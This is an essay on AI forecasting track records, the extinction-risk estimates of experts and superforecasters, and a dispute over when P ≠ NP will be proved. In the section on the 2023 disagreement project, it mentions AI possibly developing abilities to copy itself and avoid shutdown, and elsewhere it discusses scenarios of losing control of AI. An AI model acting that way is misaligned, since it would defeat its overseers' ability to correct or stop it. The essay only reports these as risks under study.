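The experts' poor forecasts justify switching to another adviser only if someone else did better, and the public did worse. In the summer of 2025, the median member of the public expected a FrontierMath score of 50% by the end of 2030, compared with the experts' 75%. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. Someone who began with the public's view would have expected 62.5% if she gave the experts half weight and 50% if she ignored them. Although the experts underestimated AI, discounting them would have made her forecast worse.

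Superforecasters have no consistent advantage over experts in forecasting AI. They did worse in 2022 and about the same on the Millennium question in 2025. They have recently expected faster progress on software tasks than experts have. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time is 2028, and the experts' is 2030.

Prediction markets and forecasting websites did somewhat better on the Millennium problems. Before AI solved one, traders in the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* gave it a 31% chance, while LEAP's experts gave 20%. The traders' probability was 1.55 times the experts', so the proof is only weak evidence that the traders were better forecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem to be solved, and in November 2025 forecasters put the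 chance at 38%. That isn't comparable with LEAP's figures, because the question didn't specify when the next solution would come. But the 17 forecasters on a stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), gave a median date of December 2035. That question required AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof.

Todd's own record shows why it is hard to find one adviser who is good on every question. He predicted that AI would complete six-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. His forecast looks much better than the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours. But he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which was worse than the panel's 10%.

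Extending a trend is the strongest alternative to expert judgment, since the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than that method. But someone still has to choose which trend to extend. Cotra calculated that the growth of time horizons from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, at a 50% success rate, while the faster recent trend implied a longer one. *AI 2027* assumed that growth would keep speeding up, and it predicted faster progress than occurred. People who know why progress sped up in 2024 may be able to choose between these trends better than a formula can.

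LEAP provides little evidence that AI specialists are the right people to make that choice, since Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. For a test score due next year, a listener would probably do best to start with the recent trend, compare it with the median of a mixed panel, and give extra weight to panelists who have done well on similar questions. Nobody yet has a record on which to base those weights for forecasts due in the 2040s.

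## Whether a record on AI capability carries over to claims about AI risk

A record of claims about AI capability can be used to judge claims about AI risk only under certain conditions. Experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics, and some people conclude that they have also underestimated how dangerous it will be. People who dismiss AI risk point instead to predicted dates for human-level AI that have passed without it, and conclude that the danger is overestimated.

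An expert's past mistakes about AI capability justify discounting her estimate of AI risk only if their cause would also distort that estimate. Suppose a sceptic expects no disaster because she thinks AI will never carry out a plan that takes longer than an hour. If AI then carries out week-long plans, she has lost her reason for expecting no disaster. Another sceptic may expect very capable AI and believe that engineers will learn to control it. If she mispredicts an AI's test score, that is little reason to doubt her claim about the engineers.

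In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) is mostly sceptical about AI's capabilities. He calls it irresponsible to predict that human-level AI will soon kill everyone, mainly because nobody has shown that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human direction. He expects people to keep making the major redesigns of AI for the foreseeable future. If AI systems start making those redesigns, his case against predictions of extinction will be much weaker.

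For a record on capability to carry over to risk, the two kinds of claim must also share evidence. Last year's test scores are good evidence about next year's, but estimating the chance of extinction also takes evidence about how AI systems acquire goals, how governments respond to warnings and how hard it would be to kill everyone. People must also be able to check at least some of the risk forecasts to find out whether those who forecast test scores well also forecast harm well.

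### Accuracy and worry in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the main attempt to test for such a link, because its participants made both short-range forecasts and long-range risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports estimates of the risk from all causes by 2100. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

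After 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their various long-term risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A listener therefore can't use this record to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

However, the test could easily have missed a modest link. With 169 people, a study will detect a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four. Luck in the accuracy scores makes a link harder to detect because it shrinks the observed correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as 0.15, which is barely at the threshold for statistical significance. Luck probably mattered a lot, since there were only 38 questions and many were about unlikely events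 or things that change slowly. The questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so the scores only partly reflect accuracy about AI.

Another reason to expect a weak link is that the tournament report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both camps make nearly the same short-range forecasts, the results can't show which to trust, however many questions resolve.

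Two other findings suggest that a person's general outlook strongly affects these estimates. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, though little of the evidence about AI bears on those risks. And participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. The Institute is testing whether that skill is an early sign of reliability on long-range questions, but so far it shows only that these participants understood what others believed.

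The samples were also unusual. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI risk is a leading concern in that movement. The experts' median estimates may therefore be higher than those of their fields.

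The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants much less, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible but had not been tested, and an effect a thousand times smaller would still change their estimates by a factor of 1,000.

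One reader noticed that three of the forecasters whom the writer Scott Alexander had singled out for their strong results (the group Samotsvety, the site Metaculus and, more tentatively, Peter Wildeford) gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader added that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because of confirmation bias.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1. But this is another claim about capability, so a yes would still leave open whether the experts' record carries over to claims about risk.

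### Twenty-two people who tried to change each other's minds

In April and May 2023 the Institute looked for questions that would narrow the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

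The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

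The two groups hardly disagreed about one important capability claim. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Forecasts of test scores bear on how soon AI will far surpass people, but they are very little help in predicting the goals of AI systems or the response of governments.

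Correcting a sceptic's forecast of AI capability could still leave their risk estimate far below the concerned group's. Suppose a sceptic reaches 0.12% by giving far-superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1.2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The 10% and 1.2% are invented, but 10% is plausible for a sceptic, because the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. If AI's recent progress persuades a listener to raise the 10% to 90%, the total rises to about 1.1%, which is nine times as high but still about an eighteenth of the concerned group's estimate.

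A record on AI capability can also test a habit of reasoning in each camp. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption has been a poor guide to AI test results since 2022, which is some reason to doubt it elsewhere, although it was a good guide on carbon capture and hydrogen. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, any of which can fail.

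The project searched for questions whose answers would substantially change people's estimates, but the results were disappointing. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic who starts at 1%, gives some event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. One of the best questions participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

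Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That has happened in at least one prominent case. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had long been less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of mind is evidence, but researchers who become more worried are more likely to make the news than those who become slightly less worried.

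Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure the spread of opinion among experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the concerned participants. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

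### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, examined the record of the best-known person to warn of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published an essay, "Death with Dignity", that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not defer to him on the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low-to-mid single digits. He gave six examples:

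1. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to lead to extinction by default.
2. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite itself and quickly transform the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.
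4. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, although Garfinkel thinks that the arguments still had serious gaps.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from theorems about rational choice. Critics say that the theorems imply little or nothing about how real systems will behave.
6. As far as Garfinkel knew, he had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

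Only the nanotechnology and 2001 forecasts gave dates that had passed. Garfinkel called the Hanson debate and the two judgments about arguments "somewhat disputable", because they count as mistakes only for readers who accept his criticisms. One commenter objected that the two clear cases come from the same very early stage of Yudkowsky's career.

Both clear cases are also mistakes about when a technology would arrive. The kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared didn't arrive by 2010, so his claim about its danger was never tested. Still, his nanotechnology forecast is more relevant than a wrong guess about a test score, because he now makes the same kind of claim about AI, that a new technology will soon arrive and very probably destroy us. If a taste for dramatic conclusions led him to make the old claim, it could also have led him to exaggerate the new one.

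Garfinkel headed the list "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a fuller review would surely make a better impression. He argued in a footnote that cherry-picking is normally bad, even when the writer admits it, but is fair when people already respect someone greatly and that person often draws attention to his own successes. A hand-picked list is a reasonable way to show admirers something they have missed, but it can't provide an error rate.

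After a long discussion, Garfinkel explained that he had found the examples by reading old papers and mailing lists, which gave him the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's work. He considered presenting the examples as those guiding beliefs, then realised that he couldn't defend that claim. The claim would have made his case stronger, because choosing the main belief behind each stage of a career doesn't depend on whether the belief turned out to be right. He also conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how far to defer, and said that he might drop the coherence example. He still maintained that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

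Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He argued that researchers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. This is a fair warning about comparing Yudkowsky with people who said little. But Garfinkel answered that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is. A person can be early because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

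Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He wanted people to correct for that and then give the corrected worldview substantial weight, because coherent views of the whole problem are rare and can help people decide which ideas to take seriously. He illustrated this with a project whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. He supposed that Yudkowsky gave those claims 90% and that he himself gave them 10%. If Yudkowsky is overconfident by a factor of two, the 90% becomes 45%. Giving that figure 30% of the weight, and Ngo's own figure the rest, produces

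0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The project therefore looks about twice as valuable as it does at 10%. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI safety.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that choosing whom to defer to can change the value of an action by several orders of magnitude. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom at something like 99.99%. At that probability, work to prevent extinction from pandemics matters only in the one world in 10,000 that AI doesn't destroy, compared with half of all worlds if the probability is 50%. Shah also objected that Ngo had compared only the probabilities that people are right. By that method, someone choosing between deworming and cash transfers would conclude that a disagreement between probabilities of 70% and 50% changes deworming's value by a factor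 of just 1.4, however much good each programme does.

Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was around 95% and that the 99.99% figure excluded what he calls miracles. At 95%, the pandemic work would have a 1 in 20 chance of mattering.

Shah and Ngo came closer to agreement as they talked. Shah accepted that a funder could reasonably give each adviser a weight and divide the money accordingly, but he pointed out that cutting one adviser's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 still moves a fifth of the money. Ngo thought that each worldview should determine the decisions that are most important according to that worldview, which would make the exact weights matter less.

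How much the exact probability matters depends on the decision. Someone can reasonably choose to study AI risk whether the probability is 5% or 95%, but someone deciding whether to take money away from pandemic prevention needs to know which figure is closer. Ngo's factor of two is a guess, since recalibration requires a long record and Garfinkel found only two dated forecasts that had clearly failed. Yudkowsky's later success in the bet about the Mathematical Olympiad adds another case, but that bet was about AI capability rather than risk.

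### Did they cry wolf?

Critics often argue that nobody should listen to people who warn about AI because the disasters they predicted didn't happen. Whether that is fair depends on what each of them predicted.

Some of the failed predictions that people remember were never made. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, though people now cite the delay as a false prediction of catastrophe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was asking for a precaution and didn't predict that the next model would cause a disaster, so the absence of a disaster wouldn't make its request a false prediction.

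Other warnings have no date. In the 2023 statement that Klainerman discusses, hundreds of AI researchers put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a probability or a deadline. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warn of "a real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress until people can't understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support tools for slowing down if that becomes necessary. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade does have a date, but it is conditional. According to the news site Common Dreams, he said that the risk from present models is low and was warning about what could happen if AI continues to develop.

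*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best recent attempt at dated risk forecasts. It asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic safety measures, five risks remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

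| Warning | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology, then extinction by default | 2010 | The technology didn't arrive, so nobody could test the rest |
| 2023 statement on extinction | None | Nothing to score |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None; depends on how fast automated research goes | Open |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 2030 | Open |
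| Hubinger: over 10% | About 2036, if development continues | Open |

The charge has one clear example here, which concerns nanotechnology. But undated warnings don't earn anyone credit for accuracy, because they can't be proved wrong. Critics can also fairly point to proposals that set the threshold for danger too low. A 2023 report by the think tank The Future Society included models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations among those that might pose an existential threat if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model trained with more than that, and it did no such harm.

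A disaster that didn't happen should also count more against a forecaster if she gave it a higher probability. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives five independent disasters a 10% chance each, there is a 59% chance that none of them happens, so that result isn't unusual. If she gives one disaster a 99% chance, there is only a 1% chance that it doesn't happen.

A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. Programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when 2000 began. They repaired a great deal of software, few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger was imaginary. Countries that spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures, so some of the alarm was probably excessive. But a conditional warning can be wrong only if its condition was met, so scorers have to check that before they count the warning as a miss.

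The forecasts for 2030 will be easier to score, but the results will be only very indirect evidence about the extinction forecasts. If 18 of the risks had a 10% chance each, the other six had a 5% chance each, and all 24 were independent, the experts would expect about two catastrophes, with an 11% chance of none. The real chance of none would be higher, because a single war or powerful model could cause several of them together. Scorers will also have to decide when AI was responsible for a financial loss, and a $100 billion loss is much less severe than a million deaths.

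Few near-term forecasts of AI risk have resolved. The closest cases are AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI raised all of those ratings in 2025, but they measure what a model could help someone do rather than harm that has occurred.

### Surveys of researchers

Counting opinions doesn't give a clear answer either, because the result depends heavily on whom surveyors ask and how. The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the result for one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered. The median researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. When the organisers of an event at Harvard asked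 their audience a similar question, the median answer was around 50%. People who attend an event on AI and extinction are more worried than most, and two more years of rapid progress may also have raised the figure.

The 2023 survey may have had a milder version of the same problem. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about 20,000 researchers were invited but only 2,778, roughly one in seven, took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined. He thought many of the questions were based on the assumption that an existential threat exists. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. Karanam, writing for the team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the results suggest researchers are not concerned about this threat.

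These researchers expected AI to reach milestones in mathematics later than it did, but that doesn't translate directly into a higher estimate of risk. The 2023 question about extinction had no deadline, so someone who once expected AI to become dangerous in 2060 and now expects it in 2035 can still give the same total probability. She should raise it only if she thinks faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, which is a common view but a separate claim.

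Surveys and statements in 2026 point to growing concern. In September Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But people who speak to reporters are self-selected, and support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is. A researcher could favour a slowdown because of a 1% chance of extinction, or because of job losses.

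### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody should base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that these estimates can't be based on how often similar events have happened, because there have been none, or on a well-tested theory of how AI would cause extinction, because no such theory exists. That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and in their view a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating very small chances of unprecedented events. They add that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

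Forecasts of small chances are hard to test against a track record. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unlikely disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if none of the 300 happens, the result favours the lower figure by only 15 to 1. Nobody has a list of 300 resolved disaster forecasts, and nobody will ever have one for extinction.

Only survivors can look back on predictions of human extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a technology that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and some people on each planet who warn of that risk. About 900 planets survive, and on all of them the warnings seem to have been false alarms. If the chance were 0.1%, about 999 planets would survive with the same record. Survivors would therefore see that every past prediction of human extinction had failed, whether the risk was 10% or 0.1%.

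Philosophers disagree about whether survival is then evidence. Some say it isn't, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Others cite John Leslie's example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen, and who surely has some reason to suspect that they meant to miss. On the second view, survival favours the 0.1% forecaster over the 10% one by only 1.1 to 1, so the disagreement has little practical importance here.

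Like Véliz's advice about alarming forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against low estimates of risk as much as high ones. A government that does nothing because it considers the risk negligible is relying on a low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever wants to restrict other people bears the burden of proof, but that is a principle about freedom and doesn't affect how large the risk is.

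Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, offer a way to plan without agreeing on probabilities. They accept much of the criticism, acknowledging that the field lacks resolved forecasts that could show whether anyone is calibrated, and that people with similar training reach very different conclusions about risk from the same data. They recommend treating forecasts as scenarios, as defence planners do. Those planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would have grave consequences, without waiting for a consensus on its probability. But budgets are limited, so planners still have to judge roughly how probable scenarios are when deciding which to fund.

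### Acting on a warning that you mostly disbelieve

A listener can discount a warning heavily and still have good reason to act on it, because the decision also depends on how bad the harm would be and how much prevention would cost. Suppose that after discounting everyone she distrusts, she gives extinction from AI a 1% chance, and that some safety measure would cut that chance by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, the measure would save 8 million lives on average. If she discounts the warnings further and gives extinction a 0.2% chance, the measure would still save 1.6 million.

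The extra discounting matters if the measure has serious downsides. About 60 million people die each year. If the measure delayed AI by a year, and AI would have prevented a tenth of that year's deaths, the delay would lead to 6 million deaths. The measure would be worth it at 1% but not at 0.2%. Someone who also counts future generations would consider extinction far worse than 8 billion deaths and might accept the delay in both cases. For measures with small downsides, such as independent testing or a duty to report accidents, the difference between 1% and 0.2% hardly matters.

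Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project reasoned this way. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the right policy was the same whether the chance that most of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than 100 may therefore still support some of the same precautions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their answers depend on how much risk they would tolerate as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

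High stakes can't replace evidence altogether. If they could, anyone could demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster, and opponents could do the same by describing a disaster that the precaution might cause. The precaution also has to work, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. In the calculation above, the reduction by a tenth is as uncertain as the 1%, and the experts who forecast AI's test scores have no record of estimating such reductions.

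## Two current disputes worked through with numbers

At the end of 2026, two disputes about AI involved experts' past mistakes. One was over whether a proof that P differs from NP was near, now that AI had solved so many other famous problems. The other was over whether people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe should lose influence because they had underestimated its abilities. Numbers help with both, as long as a listener keeps track of which inputs have been measured and which she has assumed.

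### What Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about

A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying every group. Proving that P ≠ NP means showing that no fast method exists for problems like this.

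Fortnow and Scott Aaronson both think P ≠ NP. Aaronson put the probability at 96% on 24 November in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They disagree about when a proof will come. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. On 3 December, Fortnow repeated his long-held belief that he won't see one in his lifetime "by man or machine".

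Neither man gave a probability, and Aaronson gave no date. The day before his post about his bones, he had asked whether the proof would come tomorrow, next month or in a year, and answered "Who the hell knows?" A proof in 2045 could make both men wrong. Comparing their views requires a date, so the calculation below uses the end of 2031.

The problem was still open when Fortnow wrote. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of discoveries too dangerous to publish. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI labs are holding back results that affect cryptography, but he is much less sure what those results are. A method for breaking a code is an algorithm, not a proof that fast algorithms don't exist, so the rumours are little reason to expect a proof that P ≠ NP.

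### What the field expected before 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, and more results followed from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several settled questions that complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, had stated views on.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. Aaronson (2026) reports that many colleagues of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, doubted the conjecture, although she never did. OpenAI's model proved it. In a later post, Aaronson (2026) says Moshkovitz has since studied the proof closely with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture.

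The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how quickly the work grows as a computer multiplies larger grids of numbers. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2 or for anything higher. OpenAI's model proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

| Question | What theorists expected | What AI proved in 2026 |
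|---|---|---|
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Opinion was divided | Yes |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | Many were extremely confident of 2 | 9/4 |
| Does 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, take exponential time? | Many results assumed so | No |
| Can a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently if it can consult the right reference function? | Most expected not | Yes |
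| Does randomness help a computer with very little memory? | Hardly anyone thought so | No |
| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out a class of quantum speedups, true? | Most expected so | Yes |
| Is VP different from VNP, an algebraic version of P and NP? | It was a standard conjecture | Yes |

If the working assumptions about 3-SAT and VP count as the field's expectations, theorists were right about three of these questions, wrong about three and divided on one. Aaronson and Fortnow wrote about the results that struck them most, so these counts don't give the field's error rate.

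These are also mostly mistakes about what is true, whereas Fortnow's claim is about when somebody will prove something. Aaronson treated these as separate questions. After the 3-SAT result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, he lowered his credence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, which is still far too slow to show that P = NP. But the refutation weakens one reason for believing that P ≠ NP, which is that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Gasarch listed this reason in a note from about 2024, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). It is weaker now because AI has found algorithms that people missed for decades.

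Fewer people wrote down when they expected proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, scores three of his own forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046. He calls that forecast "right literally but wrong really" because he was thinking of 10 to 20 years and the proof took less than one.

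*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) is close to a test of Fortnow's claim, because it concerns the same kind of prediction by his co-blogger. One example is a conjecture of Erdős and Turán about evenly spaced numbers in certain infinite sets. People had proved it for three evenly spaced numbers. Gasarch thought they might manage four and that anything beyond was out of reach, but OpenAI's model proved it for every length. However, the post covers only conjectures that were later proved, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

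### Whether the surprises count against Fortnow

Fortnow (2026) made the same prediction in June, before AI had solved a Millennium problem. *Respect the P v NP Problem* argued that AI had recently disproved a conjecture of Erdős, but that there was "a huge chasm" between such conjectures and the Millennium problems. That part of his argument failed within three months, when AI produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

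The rest of Fortnow's argument has held up better. His main reason is that nobody knows how to reason about everything a fast program might do, except by running it. The proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't refute this, because it concerns a restricted kind of computation that builds polynomials by adding and multiplying. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such computations may be much weaker than ordinary programs. For instance, a computer using random numbers can quickly tell whether one of these calculations always gives zero, while the matching question about ordinary logic circuits is among the hardest problems in NP. He concludes that the proof provides no technique for handling the full power of computation.

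Aaronson had never expected it to be much easier to prove that the matrix multiplication exponent is above 2 than to prove that P ≠ NP. AI's success on the matrix problem could mean that P ≠ NP is within reach, or that Aaronson had overestimated the problem's difficulty. Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it "never occurred" to him that anyone would prove 9/4 optimal, which fits either reading.

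Fortnow also argues that a proof would have to rule out infinitely many possible algorithms. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, as a reader of his June post pointed out, Alan Turing's simple proof about the halting problem rules out every possible algorithm, fast or slow. Another reader correctly replied that limits on speed make the task harder, but that difficulty comes from the limits, not from the number of algorithms.

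Fortnow also admits that he failed to foresee what AI could do. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he quotes his 2022 article, which said that AI was a long way from filling in and checking the details of his proofs. He writes that he failed to imagine AI would find the proofs itself within five years, and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP. That exception needs its own justification, and his only one is that he thinks the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with alone.

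Aaronson has also made mistakes. He was right to doubt that the matrix exponent was 2, but he misjudged how hard the proof would be. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that when someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away, he advised against being sure. News of the proof came the next morning. When AI proved the conjecture that bears his name, he joked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) that people should listen to him more in future. Most of his colleagues had expected the same result, so being right about it is no reason to prefer his judgment to theirs.

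### From a starting credence to a range

A listener can now estimate the chance that somebody publishes a correct proof that P ≠ NP by the end of 2031. The calculation needs these inputs:

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the problems given to OpenAI's AI that it had solved by October | Under 10% | Measured |
| Credence before hearing either man | 2%, 10% or 40% | Assumed |
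| Theorists' false dismissal rate before 2026 | 30%, held as firmly as if from ten cases | Assumed |
| Recent misses about timing | Six | Counted, but from posts about surprises |
| Theorists' correct dismissal rate | 90% | Assumed |
| How much likelier Aaronson is to say "not far" if a proof is coming | Twice | Assumed |

The success rate comes from Fortnow (2026), *Open No More*. Someone who thinks P versus NP is much harder than the typical problem on OpenAI's list should start with an estimate well below 10%, though someone impressed by the pace of improvement could start well above it. In June Fortnow wrote that there were hundreds of failed attempts for every AI proof, which implies a success rate below 1%, but on a different set of problems.

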